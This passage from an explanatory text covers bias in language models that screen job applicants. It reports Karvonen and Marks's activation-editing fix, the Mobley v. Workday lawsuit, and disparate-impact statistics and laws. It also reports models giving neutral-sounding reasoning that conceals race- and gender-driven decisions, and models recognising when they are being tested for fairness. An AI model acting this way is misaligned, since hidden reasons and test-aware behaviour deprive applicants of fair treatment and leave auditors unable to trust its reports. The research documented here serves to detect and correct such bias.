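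Only the last step of this calculation is readable, though, because an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities. A user can see that the bird's throat matched a sparrow's throat but not why the network rated them as similar, and the reason might be the lighting. These networks also choose among a fixed set of labels, which is a much narrower task than driving through traffic or reading an essay.

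Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by turning text or images into a table first. For example, an employer could ask applicants for their qualifications and years of experience and score the answers with a published list of points. Applicants could check the result as easily as Jana checks hers, but the list would ignore everything else in their CVs and cover letters. An employer who wants software to assess that material too will have to use a language model.

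## Race and gender inside language models that screen job applicants

Amazon tried to automate résumé screening before today's language models existed. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon's engineers had started building a tool in 2014 that gave applicants one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers corrected the faults they knew about but could not be sure there were no others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

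An employer can now screen résumés with a general-purpose language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, without first training a model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether race and gender affect such a model's decisions, then tried to remove the effect by changing numbers inside the model.

### Identical résumés with different names

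Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés from IT workers. They made versions of each with the same qualifications but different names and pronouns, suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They showed a model one version at a time and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the employer should interview the person. Any difference in interview rates between the versions must come from the names and pronouns or from chance.

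The tests covered commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open-weight models. Every request included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal trouble and prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. A third asked the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest explained that bias for or against any group undermines trust in the process.

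The instructions seemed to work in a simple version of the test. Averaged over the four instructions, no model had a race gap above about two percentage points, though GPT-4o favoured women by nearly seven points under one of them. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the average race gap rose to between 6 and 9 points in the three commercial models, and from 2 points to nearly 12 in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. The table gives the interview rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

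| Instruction | White, simple test | Black, simple test | White, with Meta's details | Black, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 82.0% | 81.5% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| No discrimination for or against any group | 77.9% | 79.3% | 42.1% | 52.9% |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 82.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% | 45.4% |
| Long statement on equal opportunity | 78.4% | 79.3% | 37.1% | 48.3% |

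The gap was widest, at about 11 points, under the two instructions that explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups.

Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions from General Motors and from Palantir, for a job in Texas.

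Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer made the race gap too small to measure reliably. It returned when Karvonen and Marks added a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Under one instruction, GPT-4o then accepted 6.3% of the White versions and 12.6% of the Black ones. The gap was only about six points, but it made a Black candidate twice as likely to get an interview.

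Karvonen and Marks consider these interactions unpredictable, but their figures suggest a partial explanation. The gaps tended to appear when a model became more selective. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B had the largest gaps of the open models, and their interview rates also fell the most when the company details were added. A slight preference can decide a close case but makes no difference to an applicant who would pass easily. If this is right, an employer who tests a model in a lenient setting and then uses it for a competitive job will miss much of the bias.

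### Colleges in place of names

Many employers remove names from applications to prevent this kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks therefore tested résumés without names, adding only a line that described the applicant as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. With Meta's description included, all four open models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. The gap averaged 7.6 points in two of the models and about 2.5 in the other two.

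A college can also suggest prestige or a field of study, so this test alone does not prove that the models responded to race. But models can work out a person's background without a name. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés that differed only in a final section about community activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background, such as Vietnamese or Indian, about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%.

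The same models hardly used this information when they scored applicants for a job. Chen and Xiao put any common difference in scores between minority and Anglo applicants at less than 0.13 points out of 100. This is reassuring, but their applicants met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them. Few cases were close enough for a slight preference to change the decision, as with the generous settings in the earlier study.

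### Neutral reasons for opposite decisions

An employer may not be able to catch a model's bias by reading its written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks studied three commercial models in settings where interview rates clearly differed by race or gender. They searched the models' written reasoning for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review it too, but found no case in which a model gave either as a reason.

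The model examined most closely was Claude 4 Sonnet, in a version with more extensive reasoning. It accepted Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision changed with the name and pronouns on 63 résumés. None of its reasoning for those 63 acknowledged race or gender. One of the résumés was from a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience and an engineering degree. The model offered an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, judging the skills transferable despite the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector experience. It rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, citing the format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company.

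Each explanation is plausible and describes real features of the résumé, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to object. The problem appears only when someone compares the two. A single pair is still weak evidence, because any small change can reverse a close decision. Karvonen and Marks could attribute the pattern to race and gender because the decisions leaned the same way across many résumés.

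*Biases in the Blind Spot* extends this finding to more models and automates the search. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model that had not seen any of the decisions to suggest facts that might sway them. Their software then wrote two versions of each application and counted how often the decision changed. They called an influence unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. On the résumés from the earlier study, five of seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had an unmentioned preference for applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. These effects were about 3 to 5 points. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the software found 85% of them.

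The models also differed in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok noted, for example, that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. But such remarks don't necessarily reflect how the model made its decision. In loan decisions, Grok often noted a person's background and called it irrelevant, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether it affected the decision.

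Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé does not require those steps, so the model can write a justification that leaves out what swayed its decision. If an employer passed that justification on to Todd Baker, he could neither trust it nor easily challenge it. He would learn more by running the model again with a different name, but he would need access to the model.

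### Moving activations to a midpoint

Because instructions did not reliably remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces. They relied on earlier findings that a property people can name, called a concept, often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If a layer produced only two activations, each text would be a point on a sheet of paper, and texts about men might tend to lie further in one direction than texts about women. Real layers produce thousands of activations, so the space has thousands of dimensions, but a concept can still correspond to a direction in it.

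To find the direction for race, the researchers ran the model on short invented scenarios from earlier work by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, some about Black people and some about White people. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose the two averages are (3.8, 3.4) and (2.6, 1.8). Their difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

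The next step is to measure how far each group lies along this direction, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first group's average has a position of 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5, and the second group's has a position of 3. The midpoint, b, is 4. When the model later reads a résumé, the software moves every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the position of v along the direction. An applicant with the activation (4, 3) has a position of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint. The software subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), leaving (3.52, 2.36). Another applicant, at (2, 2.5), has a position of 3.2, which is 0.8 below the midpoint, so the software adds the same amount, giving (2.48, 3.14). Both applicants now have a position of 4, so the rest of the network cannot use this direction to distinguish them. The edit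 preserves their other differences, which in a real network would include differences in experience and skills.

Karvonen and Marks also tried a cruder edit that sets the position to zero. It would turn (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84), which is six times as far as the move to the midpoint and may be outside the network's normal range of activations. After this edit, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers. The midpoint edit is less disruptive because the midpoint lies between values that the network normally produces.

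In an additional step called whitening, the researchers divide each number in the difference by how much that activation usually varies before setting the direction, so that a few highly variable activations do not dominate. The software then applies the edit for race and gender together, in every layer and for every fragment of text.

To do this, the researchers only needed to find where the model represents race and gender, which requires much less understanding than fully explaining its decisions. They did not need to understand individual neurons or know how the model weighs a degree against five years of experience.

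### Remaining gaps and side effects

The table shows the results for the four open models with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Race gap before, in points | Race gap after, in points | Share of all candidates accepted | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
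| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.71 |

After the edit, the average gap was below 2.5 points in every setting that Karvonen and Marks tested, and usually below 1. The edit also shrank the gap between applicants from different colleges, although the researchers had derived the direction from scenarios that never used those colleges. This result is their best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college, and it suggests that the direction represents more than a list of names.

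The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 points under the legal reminder and Black candidates by 1.8 points under the long statement. With Meta's description, the largest gap left under any single instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. Some of these remaining gaps are probably due to chance, because there were so few résumés.

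A more serious concern is that the edit can change how strict a model is. Under the legal reminder, Gemma-3 12B accepted 43% of White candidates and 56% of Black candidates before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Closing the gap did not require raising both rates above 70%, so the edit must have altered something else about the decision, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. In the simple test, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. An employer would have to recheck an edited model's strictness for each kind of job and confirm that it still prefers the better-qualified applicants.

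The method also requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer who rents such a model over the internet can't use it either. The developers could, but applicants and employers would then have to trust them to do it properly, unless the developers gave an auditor access.

Even with full access, the edit removes only what lies along the chosen direction. A network may also represent race in other directions, or in combinations of activations that no straight line captures. The tests with college names are reassuring for one kind of clue, but they don't cover properties for which nobody has computed a direction. Karvonen and Marks compared Black and White candidates, and men and women, but did not study age, disability or other ethnic groups. Somebody has to suspect a fault before they can repair it this way, as with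 the pneumonia network, whose developers knew about its error with asthma but worried that it might make a similar one with pregnancy.

### Newer models and other groups

All the models in that study are now old, and research from 2026 suggests that preferences by race and gender have changed between generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 of these and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, each number would usually be within about 40 of 698.

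GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men. All 13 newer models either had no clear race gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear race or gender gap. Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, and some other models from 2026 still favoured Black applicants, so these results are weak evidence that a correction first went too far and then settled.

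*The Audit Decides the Verdict* supports the idea that race and gender gaps are shrinking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. When the models rated applicants one at a time, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Being first on a list of four candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

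Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately kept their requests minimal, and Gao and colleagues gave the company's name and location without describing its culture. Karvonen and Marks also found little racial bias in their simple test. The newer results therefore do not show how current models behave when given a long company description and a strict limit on interviews, which is the setting employers should worry about most.

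A current model may also recognise when it is being tested for fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, side by side, and later asked what the request was for. In 89% of the answers, the models described a test of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% when varied applications concealed the comparison. In the side-by-side test, the models ranked the four applicants equally every time. They did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, the ties don't show an auditor which group a model would prefer when applicants are closely matched.

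Tests that forbid ties can give misleading results. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between nearly identical résumés, minority applicants appeared to succeed only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. The difference vanished when the models were allowed to call a tie, because they had mostly been picking whichever résumé came first. The gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study cannot have arisen this way, because their models judged each résumé separately.

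An average gap of zero can also hide unequal treatment. If GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured each group in 698 pairs, the average gap would have been zero, but the result would still have depended on the name in one pair in 17. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found no overall effect of caste-associated surnames in four open models, but some large differences between individual scores. For an IT job, one model gave a résumé missing two required qualifications 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some extremes are inevitable among thousands of scores, but these differences could still harm applicants who get the lower score.

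### Disability, age and the wording of adverts

A language model that doesn't disadvantage women or Black applicants may still disadvantage other groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. The 20 models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. By comparison, an earlier review of field experiments found that human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones.

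Wang and colleagues trace these preferences to post-training. In this stage, developers take a model that has learned from ordinary text and adapt it to human instructions and values. The researchers compared ten post-trained models with their earlier versions and found that post-training had strengthened all three effects, but had also made the models far more responsive to qualifications.

They then looked inside Olmo-3-32B, an open model whose training data are public, with a method related to Karvonen and Marks's. They changed one label on a résumé, measured how the activations moved, and calculated how far that movement pushed the output towards choosing the candidate. In the last layer, post-training had shifted this effect in favour of Black candidates and women and slightly against disabled people. In the safety part of the training data, texts that advocate equality were 40% rarer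 for disability than for race. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the difference, but confirming it would require retraining the model on a different mix of texts.

Older applicants also fare worse. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose between two candidates, and varied graduation dates to suggest that one was under 35 or over 45. After post-training, all ten favoured the younger candidates, by between 1 and 13 points. The models' choices also became more alike. At least nine of the ten usually rejected the same person in 17.3% of cases, up from 5.6% before post-training. The figure was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of this agreement seems to come from similar assessments of who is qualified. Still, when a biased employer rejects an older applicant, applying to another employer helps less if that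 employer's model has the same bias.

One recent result points the opposite way on race and gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small open models that can run on a home computer. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the models' recommendation scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for non-White candidates. The models rated how well a job suited a person, not whether to interview them, and the profiles stated gender or race outright. So a model could suggest fewer jobs advertised as "competitive" to a woman and still favour her if she applied.

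*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports that, in tests, older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but that most of the models offered women less pay. An employer who checked only the interview stage would have concluded that the models favoured women.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

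These tests mostly check whether a model treats identical résumés identically, which does not guarantee equal results for groups of real applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women have. A model that interviews everybody with the certificate passes the matched-résumé test and interviews 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Editing gender out of its activations would not change these rates. Whether the result is fair depends on whether the job really needs the certificate, and perhaps on why fewer women have one.

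Gao and colleagues regard a preference for or against Black candidates as unfair, and they reject the argument some people might make that favoring Black candidates offsets discrimination by human employers. One practical reason to agree is that the two biases don't necessarily affect the same people. A Black applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager gains nothing when another company's software gives someone else an interview.

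Disability is harder to fit into this framework. As Wang and colleagues point out, American disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation, not merely to treat everyone the same. If two applicants each have a two-year gap in their work history, and one spent those years recovering from an injury that left her disabled, a model that ignores disability will count the gap equally against both. Moving the model's activations to a midpoint between those for disabled and non-disabled people could remove a prejudice against her, but it could also remove the information the model needs to allow for the gap.

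## Mobley v. Workday and proving discrimination by hiring software

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same résumé under two names. A rejected applicant usually can't do this, and may not know what software the employer used. Derek Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections when he sued Workday in February 2023. Many large American employers use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. His lawsuit has become the leading American test of how applicants can prove that such software discriminates. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

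### More than a hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer turned him down. One was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing a similar job as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no person had read it.

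The number of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But if Mobley applied for competitive jobs and had a 2% chance at each, he would have a 13% chance of getting no offers from 100 applications, even without discrimination.

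A Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that "the claims in the suit are false," that customers control their own hiring, and that the tools look only at qualifications, not at traits such as race, age or disability. That would answer a charge of deliberate discrimination but not the charge that remains, because a test of qualifications can also be unlawful if it shuts out one group without good reason.

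### When a software company counts as an employer

Workday first argued that it sells software and hires nobody on its customers' behalf. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that this could cover Workday.

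Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet maker. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, the maker is not responsible, because the software only carries out the employer's rule. Workday's tools allegedly take part in the decision by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin also considered a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. If vendors could not be agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

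Someone therefore has to know roughly what the software does before a court can hold its maker liable, but a description of its features may be enough. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool extracts skills from a job advert and an application, compares them, and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin does not say in her orders whether Workday's tools use neural networks, and her reasoning does not depend on whether they do.

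The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone. Even if Workday knew that they did, that would not establish intent. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. Under that legal theory, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even without intent.

### From one applicant to 15,000

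In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but had not recommended. At this stage Mobley only had to plausibly allege that they had a common complaint. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to leave its victims uninformed.

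The age claim also faces a legal obstacle unrelated to the software. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. Lin disagreed, most recently in a March 2026 ruling reported by HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ended, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). A higher court could still end the claim later, regardless of the data.

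On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed further claims under California law, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also kept a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes. She removed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools for its own hiring. The reason was procedural, as the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add either one.

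In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people, that two different companies built the disputed features, and that each customer decides which to switch on. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. They concern whether people can sue together, not whether the software discriminated against them.

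### Counting who gets through

Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for better jobs. The requirements kept out most Black employees. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes the three steps that courts now follow. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would serve the employer equally well with less effect on the group.

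For the initial disparity, American agencies have used a rule of thumb since 1978. If one racial group's selection rate, or one sex's, is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Statisticians also check whether chance could explain the gap, by dividing it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined. A result above about 2 is usually called significant. The two tests can give conflicting results, as in these invented figures.

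| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Ratio of rates | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 15 of 50 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Large firm | 150 of 500 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| National chain | 30,000 of 100,000 (30%) | 5,400 of 20,000 (27%) | 0.90 | 8.5 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The national chain passes, even though its gap is almost certainly real and 600 more Black applicants would have advanced if they had advanced at the same rate as White applicants. The four-fifths rule could therefore miss a disparity that affects a great many people when software handles hundreds of millions of applications a year.

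Nobody has to understand the model to do this arithmetic. But Title VII, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, requires a plaintiff to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could help a plaintiff challenge a neural network, whose individual weights mean little. In Mobley's case, Lin accepted the use of Workday's screening tools as the practice.

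The plaintiffs do need data that lets them compare applicants for the same job. Suppose one employer advances half of its applicants and another advances a tenth, and each treats older and younger people identically. If 800 of 1,000 younger applicants apply to the first employer but only 400 of 1,000 older ones do, and the rest apply to the second, then 42% of the younger group and 26% of the older group advance overall. The combined figures fail the four-fifths rule, although neither employer favours either group. Comparing applicants for the same job avoids this mistake and may help answer Workday's point that its customers use the tools differently.

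The plaintiffs must also separate the software's effect from the recruiters'. A good way would be to compare the scores the software gave each group before any recruiter saw them. Another would be to check whether older applicants' chances fell when an employer switched a feature on. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is some evidence that the software was not the cause, but the plaintiffs' accounts do not measure how often each kind of employer rejects people.

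According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation year as a stand-in for age when identifying people to notify. Graduation year could also be used in statistical analysis, but some older applicants leave it out, so those who remain in the data may not be typical.

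Workday has run its own bias tests and cites them when defending itself to the press. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The plaintiffs therefore lack what may be the most direct measurements of the disparity.

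### Is the score related to the job?

An employer can defend a score without understanding it, by showing that people with higher scores later do better work. This evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the pneumonia records. The employer sees only how the people it hired performed. If managers rate older workers unfairly, a model that predicts those ratings will look accurate. A score used by thousands of employers may also predict performance well in one job and badly in another.

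A score can also predict well overall and still include an input that only harms one group. Suppose an employer uses a score that gives up to 80 points for skills and up to 20 for having no gaps in employment. After six months, the employer removes the points for having no gaps and tries the new version for another six months.

| | Skills and gaps | Skills only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a disability who advance | 30% | 29% |
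| Disabled applicants who advance | 18% | 27% |
| Ratio of rates | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| New staff whose work is rated good after a year | 70% | 70% |

The original score passes a general test of job-relatedness because its skills component predicts good work. But the employer loses nothing here by removing the gap component, and doing so nearly eliminates the disparity. A plaintiff who knew about the component could challenge the defence and propose the score without it as the less discriminatory alternative. With only the selection rates, the plaintiff would know that something was wrong but not what to change.

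Developers can look for alternatives without knowing which inputs matter, by training many models and choosing one that is equally accurate and has a smaller disparity. Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same records about equally well, which suggests that developers may find one. A plaintiff usually lacks the data and computing power for such a search, so she depends more on knowing which inputs matter.

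Age claims, the largest part of Mobley's case so far, follow a different rule. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Understanding the model is still useful, because a court can hardly judge whether a factor is reasonable without knowing what the factor is.

### Employment gaps as a sign of illness

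Hughes has had cancer and has asthma. She claims that Workday's tools can detect signs of ill health, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, and screen people out on that basis. In June 2026 Lin held that Hughes could add these allegations to her complaint, but did not find that the tools use such proxies.

Proving it would be harder than proving a racial disparity, because employers rarely have reliable records of which applicants have had cancer. Without those records, nobody can compare selection rates for applicants who have and haven't had it. An expert with access to the software could instead run the same résumé with and without a one-year gap. If the score changed, Hughes would still need evidence that gaps are more common among people with her condition, which medical or labour statistics might supply.

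The alleged proxies include Mobley's college for race and his 1995 graduation for age. He may not need to prove that the software used either one. If Black applicants consistently get lower scores than others with similar qualifications, the disparity exists whichever part of the résumé causes it. Identifying the proxy matters when Workday defends the scores or a court has to order a repair.

### Federal withdrawal and new state laws

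The federal government has largely stopped helping plaintiffs with such evidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. It cited its own guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) that the order does not affect private lawsuits. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, which has expressly included disparate impact since 1991. But private plaintiffs now have to obtain the data and pay the experts themselves.

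*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes how several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Its law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, which is one of the few rules that require someone to know how a model uses its inputs. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a new one in May 2026. In Connecticut, since 1 October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants more about their tools, including the kinds of data the tools use.

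California's rules, in force since October 2025, also make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant. This gives companies a reason to disclose their tests, since courts generally do not let a party rely on privileged material while keeping it from the other side.

### New York's published audits

New York City tried to make disparities visible without a lawsuit. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often each group is selected or scores above the median, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, so Hughes could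 not have learned from one whether a tool disadvantaged older applicants.

Few employers seem to have published an audit. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

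The city did little to find out. Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The city had found one violation among 32 companies; the comptroller's staff re-examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, which might make penalties of up to $1,500 a day for repeated violations a real threat. But an employer can avoid those penalties by publishing an audit, no matter how bad the results are.

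### Asking for the score itself

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, rely instead on consumer-reporting law, mainly the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. That act lets Americans see and dispute what credit agencies hold about them, and it also covers reports that companies compile for employers, such as background checks. Eightfold sells software that builds profiles of applicants and scores them for employers. The plaintiffs say it does this without the required disclosures. The outcome may depend largely on whether Eightfold gathers information about people, as a credit agency does, or only processes what applicants and employers give it.

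If the Act applies, an employer that intends to reject someone because of a report must first give her a copy and tell her about her rights. She could then learn that the software had missed a qualification or confused her with somebody else. CK sought something similar from Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, but the American law does not require an explanation of how the score was calculated. The Act also lets an agency leave certain scores and predictions out of the file it shows people on request, so the copy from the employer could matter more.

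An applicant who scores 2 out of 5 cannot tell from that score alone whether the software discriminates, because they don't know what people of another race or age received. But Mobley's lawyers could prove a disparity across thousands of applicants without finding a mistake in anyone's file. If many applicants obtained their scores and shared them with a researcher, along with their ages and qualifications, the researcher could begin to measure a disparity before anybody went to court.

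## Explaining a self-driving car's decisions to its safety driver

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during tests and takes over when it makes a mistake, and may have only a second or two to do so. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was doing this in a Humvee steered by a neural network. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that the Humvee suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and that he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. He had to work out the cause afterwards, in the laboratory.

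### Grass beside the road

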